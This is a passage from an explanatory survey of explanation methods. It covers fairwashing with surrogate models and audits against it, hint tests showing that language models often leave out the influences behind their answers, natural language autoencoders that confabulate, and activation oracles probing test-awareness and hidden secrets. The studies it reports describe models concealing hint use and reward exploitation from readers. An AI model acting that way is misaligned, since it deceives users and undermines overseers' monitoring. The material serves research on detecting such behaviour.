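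If $E_+$ and $B$ disagree about a case, then either $E_+$ disagrees with $B_+$ or $B_+$ disagrees with $B$. The proof uses this fact once to get from $B$ to $B_+$ and once to get back, which is why $\epsilon_R$ counts twice.

Suppose the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the bank's model on 3% of applicants, the best model without gender disagrees with it on 2%, and $\epsilon_A$ is 1%. A surrogate without gender then disagrees with the bank's model on at most $3+2\times2+1=8\%$ of applicants, so its fidelity is at least 92%. The restriction error $\epsilon_R$ is small when the other features can stand in for gender. If they carried no information about gender and the model relied on it heavily, $\epsilon_R$ would be large and the theorem would guarantee little.

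### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The top features to exclude were race and gender, and the top ones to include were earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants from US state courts to build a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. One of its rules classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Because the model consisted of nested if-then rules, the researchers could show some participants how it worked and measure how many would still trust it. It predicted the outcome correctly for 83% of the defendants in the test data.

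The researchers built three surrogates by controlling which features could appear in the rules. Then 41 of the students each saw either the model or one surrogate, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
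| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

All three surrogates had similar fidelity, so fidelity cannot explain the differences in trust. In their written reasons, the students also mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations described correlations and not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model. Even the surrogate with the highest fidelity was misleading in one respect, because it included jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use.

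Each group had only about ten people. The 9.1% is one person out of 11, so the claim that a misleading surrogate made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model depends on a single answer. The effect of leaving out race and gender is clearer. Only about two of the 21 people who saw those features trusted the model, compared with nearly four in five of the others. The difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people, too few to show that including jail terms and missed court dates increased trust.

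The six remaining students could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and the approach works only if people ask about the right feature and the provider lets them.

### Searching for a fair-looking surrogate

A surrogate can also make a model look fairer by differing from it on some decisions. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate copies these decisions, except that it refuses five of the approved men and approves five of the refused women. The gap falls to 10 points, yet the surrogate still agrees with the model on 190 of the 200 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. If only 20 of the 200 applicants were women and the model's approval rates were the same, the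 surrogate could halve the gap by approving two more women, with a fidelity of 99%.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for such surrogates with an algorithm they called LaundryML. It looks for rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule that applies determines the output, and minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{misc}+\beta\,\mathrm{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

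Here $\mathrm{misc}$ is the share of cases in which the rule list disagrees with the model, $\mathrm{unfairness}$ is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outputs, and $K$ is the number of rules. Raising $\beta$ gives more weight to looking fair, and raising $\lambda$ favours shorter lists. The researchers generated 50 rule lists for each setting, and a dishonest company could choose the most convenient one.

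They imagined a group of people who suspect discrimination and demand an explanation. For each of two datasets, they trained a random forest and then chose the rule list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the forest. On Adult Income, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women fell from 0.13 to 0.058 with a fidelity of 90.8%. On the recidivism data behind COMPAS, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%. The rule list therefore gave a different prediction from the forest for about one person in four, often enough that a careful recipient should question it.

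The surrogates also looked harmless when an auditing tool ranked their features by influence. Gender dropped from second place in the Adult Income forest to last in its surrogate, and race dropped from fifth to thirteenth on the recidivism data. A ranking computed on the surrogate does not show which features influenced the forest that made the decisions.

LaundryML can also produce a separate rule list for each person who complains. In the Adult Income experiment, it found one for all 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction and whose neighbourhood showed a gap above 0.05. Each list gave the woman the same prediction as the forest but showed no gap among similar people. This is much easier than imitating the forest for everyone, because each list had to match only one prediction. A list that gives everyone in the neighbourhood the unfavourable prediction would match it and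 show no gap. Someone who receives a surrogate for their own case therefore needs to know how well it matches the model for other people.

### New applicants and updated models

An auditor could try to expose a tailored surrogate by testing it on people the company did not have in mind when building it. The 2019 experiments gave this idea some support, because fidelity tended to be slightly lower for new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested the idea on four datasets with four types of model. This time they maximised fidelity subject to a limit on unfairness and repeated the search for 300 limits, which showed how much fidelity was lost with each reduction in apparent unfairness.

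The table gives their results for logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model, by whichever of four fairness measures they used. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in the models | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | women and men | 16–17 points | above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | people aged 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | above 96% |
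| COMPAS | African American and white defendants | 24–28 points | above 81% |
| Default Credit | women and men | 2–3 points | above 90% |

The Default Credit models had little unfairness for a surrogate to hide, so that row is weak evidence. On COMPAS, surrogates trained without any fairness limit were not much more faithful to the models' outputs, so the lower fidelity is not mainly a sign of manipulation.

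The surrogates did almost as well on people the company had not used to build them. Most would therefore have passed a test on a second group, and a company could use the same surrogate to justify later decisions. The surrogates often worked for other models too. In one Adult Income experiment, a surrogate built for a neural network had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model. A company could update its model and keep the old explanation, although surrogates did not transfer for some combinations of model and fairness limit.

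Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the risk by finding the fairest-looking surrogate possible at each level of fidelity. If surrogates with 95% fidelity range from fair to very unfair, high fidelity doesn't protect a recipient from a company that picks the fair one. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS. The calculation shows how much a company could mislead, but not whether it has done so.

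### Comparing errors between groups

An auditor can check for a fairwashed surrogate by looking at how its errors affect each group. Comparing ordinary fidelity between groups is not enough. In the example with 200 applicants, the surrogate's fidelity is 95% for both men and women, yet it hides half of the gap because its errors disadvantage men and favour women.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that the change in apparent fairness depends on these directions. If $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_B$ are the gaps between men's and women's approval rates under the surrogate and the model, then

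$$\Delta_E-\Delta_B=\overline{(E-B)}_{\text{men}}-\overline{(E-B)}_{\text{women}}$$

where the bars denote averages over each group. An approval that the surrogate adds counts as $+1$ and one that it removes as $-1$. In the example, the averages are $-0.05$ for men and $+0.05$ for women, so the gap shrinks by 0.10.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned this pattern into a test called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor needs the records of the people who complained, their groups, the model's decisions about them, and permission to run the surrogate, but no access to the model itself. For each group $a$, the auditor calculates the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate repeats, $T^+_a$, and the share of its refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals, $F^+_a$. In the example, $T^+$ is 92% for men and 100% for women, while $F^+$ is 0% for men and 8%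 for women. The test also includes the corresponding rates for refusals, $T^-_a=1-F^+_a$ and $F^-_a=1-T^+_a$, and combines all four into one score:

$$C_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathrm{KL}(C_0,C_1),\qquad C_a=[\,T^+_a,\;F^+_a,\;T^-_a,\;F^-_a\,]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the score exceeds a cutoff, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

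An honest surrogate can also understate unfairness. Suppose a surrogate has the same $T^+$ and $F^+$ for both groups, so that nothing about its errors suggests manipulation. Shamsabadi and colleagues derived a formula that in this case reduces to

$$\Delta_E=(T^+-F^+)\,\Delta_B$$

If a surrogate repeats 90% of the model's approvals and approves 10% of the applicants the model refused, the bank's approval rates of 60% and 40% for the two groups become 58% and 42%. The gap falls from 20 to 16 points, although the errors are equally common in both groups and the test score is zero. The researchers conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the model is unfair. This conclusion is too general, because a surrogate whose errors differ between groups can also preserve or exaggerate the gap.

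Surrogates often match the original model less closely for some groups than for others, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Balagopalan and colleagues trained ordinary surrogates on four datasets. The average difference in fidelity between groups reached 7.4 percentage points, and in one case fidelity for the worst-served group was 13.5 points below the overall average. Both results came from data on five racial groups of law students. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. A simple model can't match a complicated one everywhere, and it may fit worst where members of one group are concentrated.

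Making the underlying model fairer reduced these differences but did not reliably remove them. For the law students, a decision tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the groups still differed by 7.0 points on a measure of how well the tree's scores separated the model's two outputs. Balancing the number of people from each group when training the surrogate did not reliably help.

The auditor therefore has to set the cutoff above the differences that honest surrogates produce. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that when a decision tree imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the tree's apparent gap raised its score about fourfold. With the same combination of models on Bank Marketing, the average score rose only from 0.048 with slight fairwashing to 0.054 with strong fairwashing, a rise smaller than the typical variation between repetitions of the experiment.

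A company that knows about the test can also build its surrogate to stay below the cutoff. One model trained on COMPAS had an unfairness gap of 0.214. With a cutoff of 0.2, the company could show a surrogate with no gap and still pass the test. With a cutoff of 0.1, the smallest gap the surrogate could show was 0.107, which still hid half of the model's unfairness. The stricter cutoff would also flag many companies that had hidden almost nothing, because surrogates of that type with only slight fairwashing scored 0.101 on average.

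An auditor with the data for this test can also count how many men and women the model approved, which reveals the gap regardless of what the surrogate shows. FRAUD-Detect is useful for checking whether the company tampered with its explanation.

### Surrogates built by outsiders

An outsider who can query the model can build their own surrogate instead of relying on the provider's. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write surrogates and find faults using only a model's predictions. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added an implausible jump in risk at a certain value.

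On average, the language model's surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for a surrogate from a conventional statistical procedure. The language model also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws, so an auditor who knew what to look for did not need a language model.

Half of these surrogates had at least 128 terms, compared with 42 for the conventional one, so a patient or a loan applicant could hardly read them. The language model also reported many other problems, but 60% of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but very small jumps in the models' outputs. None of the stroke models was designed to recognise the queries and respond with a harmless rule, as a dishonest lender's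 model might be.

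## Explanations written by language models

LIME, SHAP and surrogate methods calculate an explanation from a model's outputs, so anyone with the same model and settings can repeat the calculation. When a language model writes the explanation, no such calculation connects its words to the cause of the decision. The language model's developers rewarded it in training for something other than accurate reporting, such as giving correct answers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn that readers take text that accompanies a process for a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this.

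Suppose the bank has a language model write out its reasoning before deciding on each loan. If the written reasoning attributes one applicant's rejection to low savings, that explanation may be plausible but not faithful to how the model made the decision.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test such a text by planting an influence themselves. In a hint test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the answer has to mention it. The usual measure is

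$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

At the bank, a tester could write in the applicant's file that the branch manager has doubts about the applicant. If the model then switches from approval to refusal and its reasoning covers only savings, the reasoning omits the factor that decided the case.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which researchers gave two models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so readers could not treat length as a sign of honesty. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before the improvement levelled off. When models learned in training to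 exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The lowest rates were for hints that appealed to the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and to an authority's opinion (53.9%).

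These figures depend partly on who or what judges the text. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints from an authority, some of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. The rate can also vary widely with the hint. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average over several kinds of hint is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would disclose one particular influence, such as an applicant's gender.

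### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Many models write a long "thinking" text before a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. A program searched each text for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

Hint words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of all these cases, in both the thinking text and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Of the 9,222 cases with a hint word in the thinking text, 63% had none in the answer.

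| Hint | What it appeals to | Cases | Hint words only in the thinking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model's own earlier answer | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unethical information | Leaked or stolen material | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Grader | The way someone will score the answer | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern | A pattern that marks the answer | 186 | 40.9% |
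| Sycophancy | The opinion of a professor or other authority | 2,037 | 38.7% |

The share varied more between models than between hints. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, although cut-off outputs may have inflated the last figure slightly. GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint in 819 cases. None of its answers contained a hint word, but 93% of its thinking texts did.

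Young suggests that training may cause the gap, though the study did not test this. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave anything that looks suspicious out of that answer without changing its thinking text, where the hint is useful. Part of the gap may also arise because a short answer omits most of the thinking text, including much that is unrelated to the hint. In either case, a user who sees only the answer is misled about the hint.

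Young calls the keyword search conservative because it misses paraphrases. But it probably also counts some texts that ignore the hint, since words on the list such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern" are common in any reasoning, and a long text has more chances to contain one. A text can also mention a hint without admitting its effect, for example by citing the professor's opinion and then presenting the same answer as the result of independent work. For hints from an authority, the search found a matching word in at least one of the two texts in 97.6% of cases, whereas the judges in Young's other study counted only 53.9% as acknowledging the influence.

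### Whether hint tests are too narrow

Some researchers object that hint tests cover only one narrow kind of unfaithfulness. A hint gives the answer to a multiple-choice question in a few words, so a model can use it without writing anything down. In a long calculation, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, and a reader could learn a lot from those steps even if the same model doesn't mention the hints it uses. Young cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and by others who argue that reasoning text can help people monitor a model even when the text isn't strictly faithful.

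But the influences a refused applicant most needs to know about resemble hints. A model can react to a foreign-sounding name or a manager's note without writing out any steps. Other kinds of test have also found unfaithful reasoning. Šekrst and Geld describe 2023 experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, though how often varied by task, which suggests that it did not always depend on the written steps. Young also cites 2026 measurements of models' internal activity, in which some models settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning.

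In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. Two experts read reasoning texts that four models wrote about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. They judged 389 of 1,183 texts unfaithful, and 185 of those led to a correct answer. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered more questions correctly than Llama 3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but more of its reasoning was unfaithful (26% against 22%).

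This is weaker evidence than a hint test, because the experts could not observe what had produced the answers. They relied on signs in the text, and the most common were skipped steps and selective explanations. But a model may carry out a step without writing it down, and experts who only read the text may partly be judging how plausible it sounds.

The objection shows that hint tests don't prove reasoning text is worthless. But it doesn't justify treating the text as a complete list of the model's reasons, because a model that acknowledges every planted hint may still omit an influence that nobody tested for.

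### Labels for learned features

Language models also write explanations of what happens inside a network. As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers often break activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, or "features", and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. To name a feature, a program collects the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model writes a label for what those texts have in common. OpenAI researchers automated this kind of labeling for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, and others later applied it to features.

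The choice of examples can make the label wrong. Suppose a feature responds to any mention of a deadline, and most strongly to deadlines in loan contracts. If the twenty strongest examples all come from loan contracts, the label will probably be "loan contracts", even if most of the texts that activate the feature are about homework or train tickets. A collection of texts without contracts would produce a different label for the same feature. As with feature visualization, the inputs that activate a unit most don't show how it responds to other inputs. Someone who wants a harmless-sounding label could choose the collection or the number of examples to produce one, without changing the model.

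Researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers themselves pointed out that this score cannot distinguish a label that describes what the unit does from one that describes something correlated with it, so a high-scoring label may fail on different data. A low score may mean that the label is poor or that the feature is hard to interpret, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* observes that scoring written labels makes it hard to separate the two.

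A label may correctly describe when a feature responds but mislead readers about what the feature does. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly to one particular name, so the obvious label would be that name. Switching off such a feature reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, normally about 3.7, by 0.7. With fifteen of these features switched off, the model still ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 98% of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have less effect on the output. The experiment covered one small model and one task, but it shows that a feature can have a convincing label even when the model performs the task almost as well without it.

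### How a natural language autoencoder works

A newer method needs no dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, at the AI company Anthropic, train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary English and a second to recover the activation from the description. The procedure has four steps:

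1. The model under study processes a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one position in one layer.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer (AV), receives a fixed request for a description, with $h$ inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description $z$ of a few short passages.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor (AR), reads $z$ without access to $h$ or the original text. It contains only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, and it outputs an estimate of $h$.
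4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between $h$ and the estimate.

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of this distance, and researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\bigl[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

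Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing this average, and 1 means it recovers every activation exactly. The Claude models' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

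Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these guesses. The loss does not require a description to be readable or true, so afterwards a penalty for moving too far from the starting style kept the descriptions readable.

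### Why a false description can pass

Suppose there are only two activations, one from texts about dogs and one from texts about baking. The verbalizer describes the first as "baking" and the second as "dogs". A reconstructor trained with this verbalizer learns to turn "baking" into the dog activation and "dogs" into the baking activation. The loss is zero even though both descriptions are false. With any number of activations, the loss stays the same if the verbalizer swaps its descriptions according to a fixed rule and the reconstructor reverses the swap.

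The first round of training and the penalty make such a complete swap unlikely, since both start from sensible guesses about the text. Partial errors are harder to exclude. Šekrst and Geld imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words alone may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the statement about softening bad news would not change the score. A false statement about the activation's purpose would also score well if its wording led the reconstructor to a similar output.

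Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two networks had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the words, but not that the words are true, because a false description such as "baking" would still lead to the dog activation after translation into French.

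Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tried to produce false descriptions. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed the guesses Claude wrote for the first round of training. When they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, later training removed it within 100 steps, out of about 780. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping to tell them apart.

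In their other main experiment, they asked Claude for guesses in which every statement was false. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 reached by one that started from ordinary guesses. Yet only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. A developer could therefore publish a tool that has a respectable reconstruction score but makes nearly all false statements.

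The researchers think a few true details may have been enough. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when instructed to say only false things, and earlier work had found that the passage about the last word matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder that started from this passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have helped, if they varied with the subject of the text in a way the reconstructor could learn.

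*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a separate project on a similar method, supports the same conclusion. It reports that the method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations sorted them into categories more accurately than the verbalizer did.

### How often the descriptions are false

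Researchers call the false statements confabulations. They can check a description for confabulations only where it makes a claim about the text the model was reading. Zhang and Turner quote figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showing that 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention.

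The share of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly the same throughout training. One might have expected it to fall, because when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the results were very noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting related false claims also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. They conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims do better because they are usually the closest.

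Later measurements on smaller models gave worse results. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training for three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They used another language model to split each description into claims and compare them with the text. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support, and its last column covers their own variant of the method.

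| Model under study | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

FVE and an index of confabulation correlated at 0.78 to 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index also counts writing defects such as contradictions and repetition, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. Still, Zhang and Turner found the same trend with a different judge. In their ordinary autoencoder, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while reconstruction improved. It is unclear why the rate stayed flat for the Claude models, since the studies differ in the models, the judges and the way they count claims.

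The descriptions became more informative at the same time. A language model that read only the descriptions from Anthropic's released autoencoders identified properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Comparing claims with the text may also make descriptions look less accurate than they are. If a model plans to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit" and the description reports this correctly, a judge who sees only the text so far may count the claim as unsupported. An auditor still cannot use the text to confirm claims about the model's plans, which are the claims that matter most.

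### Activation oracles and proposed remedies

An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation together with a question, such as whether the model that produced the activation is aware of being tested. Researchers train the oracle on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, for instance because an instruction at the start determined how the model would behave. They can then ask about the specific property they care about, but the question suggests an answer. If an auditor asks whether the bank's model is considering the applicant's gender, the oracle may say yes because this is plausible in a loan case.

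Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. When one oracle had to explain an answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated, made-up story about a memorable brand name. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made such errors more common.

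Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to separate what a model reads from an activation from what it guesses. In their method, AVPO, one model reconstructs the original text from the activation without seeing any question, and a second model answers questions using only the reconstructed text, which people can inspect. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of AVPO scored 0.62 out of 1 on questions about the text, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.49 for the best earlier method.

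The comparison somewhat favours AVPO, because the model that judged the answers had also supplied the rewards during AVPO's training. More than a third of that version's reconstructions were highly repetitive. AVPO also has a narrower scope, because it estimates what information from a text an activation preserves, not what the model does with that information. The auditor usually has the text already.

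Lek and colleagues instead change the reward, because the standard one ignores some true and useful statements. Suppose an activation points east, west, north or south with equal probability, and a description correctly says that it is "horizontal". The reconstructor has to give one estimate $u$. If both vectors have length 1 and $\mu$ is the average of the directions that remain possible, the expected error is

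$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-u\|^2=2-2\,\mu\cdot u$$

East and west cancel out, so $\mu$ is zero and the error is 2 for any estimate. Without the description, all four directions cancel out and the error is also 2, so the verbalizer gains nothing by ruling out half of the possibilities.

Their variant, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the word "horizontal" now helps, because it leaves east as the likely answer. As the table shows, Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims than standard training for all three models, though at least six in ten of its claims were still unsupported. Its descriptions were about as informative overall. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not check claims against the text either, so unsupported wording can still earn a reward if it helps to predict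 the activation. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes another change to the verbalizer's reward.

### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding by other methods, because some of the claims in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trust claims more when they recur at several neighbouring positions in a text, since these are more often true.

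The researchers' best evidence comes from cases where a description led to something they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the reply began, as if the user were not a native English speaker. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language.

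The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In roughly half the attempts, the model changed its rhyme to match.

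*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence that descriptions of activations can reveal what a model conceals. The researchers used models trained to conceal a secret word. They described the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of them. Anthropic also reports that access to such descriptions helped automated auditors find a motive planted in a model, although the auditors still failed in most attempts.

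The evidence is weaker when nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic reports that 26% of problems in a standard coding test, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations, produced descriptions suggesting that Claude was aware of being tested. The figure generally rose or fell as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic or altered the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only registers artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. They add that descriptions are easiest to check independently for ordinary behaviour, but that there may be no known answer to check them against for hidden aims and deception, which the tool is meant to uncover.

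## What the display adds, removes and rewords

Few people see the raw output of an explanation method. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a gradient method returns about 150,000 signed numbers. Software turns these into a heatmap, just as it turns a loan applicant's attributions into a short list or a letter. If $g(f,x)$ is the explanation of model $f$ for input $x$, the reader sees $d(g(f,x))$, where $d$ is the display. Different choices of $d$ can lead a reader to different conclusions about a model from the same attributions.

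### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows one brightness per pixel, but a gradient method returns a value for each colour channel. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) notes that programs typically combine these values by adding them or taking their norm, a measure of their overall size. If a pixel has attributions of +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, it looks irrelevant when the program uses the sum, which is 0, but important when it uses the Euclidean norm, which is about 4.2.

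The table shows how some common further steps, applied one after another, change the attributions of five neighbouring pixels whose channels the software has already combined. Positive attributions favour the predicted class and negative ones count against it.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | −8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Divide by the largest value | −0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
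| Drop the signs | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Cap attributions at 8 and rescale | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average each pixel with its neighbours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Without its sign, pixel 1 looks like weak evidence for the class. After capping, it is as bright as pixel 5, whose attribution is five times as large. Smoothing then makes pixel 2, which had an attribution of zero, brighter than pixel 3.

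There are good reasons to cap a heatmap's values and to drop their signs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) explains that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, so a heatmap without a cap may be almost entirely black. It recommends capping at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels in a 224-by-224 image the same full brightness. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) dropped the signs because it looked for the parts of a brain scan that drive a prediction in either direction. But a doctor who wants to know whether a shadow made a diagnosis more or less likely needs the sign.

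*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) drew its heatmaps once with absolute values and once with different colours for positive and negative importance. It also compared explanations with and without signs. Removing the signs can reverse the result of a comparison, because two explanations that are exact negatives of each other have a rank correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without them.

Many displays also hide weak values. The neuroimaging study smoothed its maps and then hid values below the 99th percentile for brain scans and the 95th for ordinary photographs, because these settings gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. The researchers could calculate scores because they knew which areas the heatmaps should highlight. Someone explaining a diagnosis for one patient usually has no such reference, and could choose the cutoff that produces the most convincing picture.

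The plotting code in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) shows how many steps can go into a published heatmap. It separates the pixels above 75% of the maximum from the rest, blurs only the stronger group, rescales both groups, and weights the stronger group by 0.8 and the weaker by 0.2. It then colours the result and blends it with the image. Ignoring the blur, a pixel at 76% of the maximum comes out about three times as strong as one at 74%.

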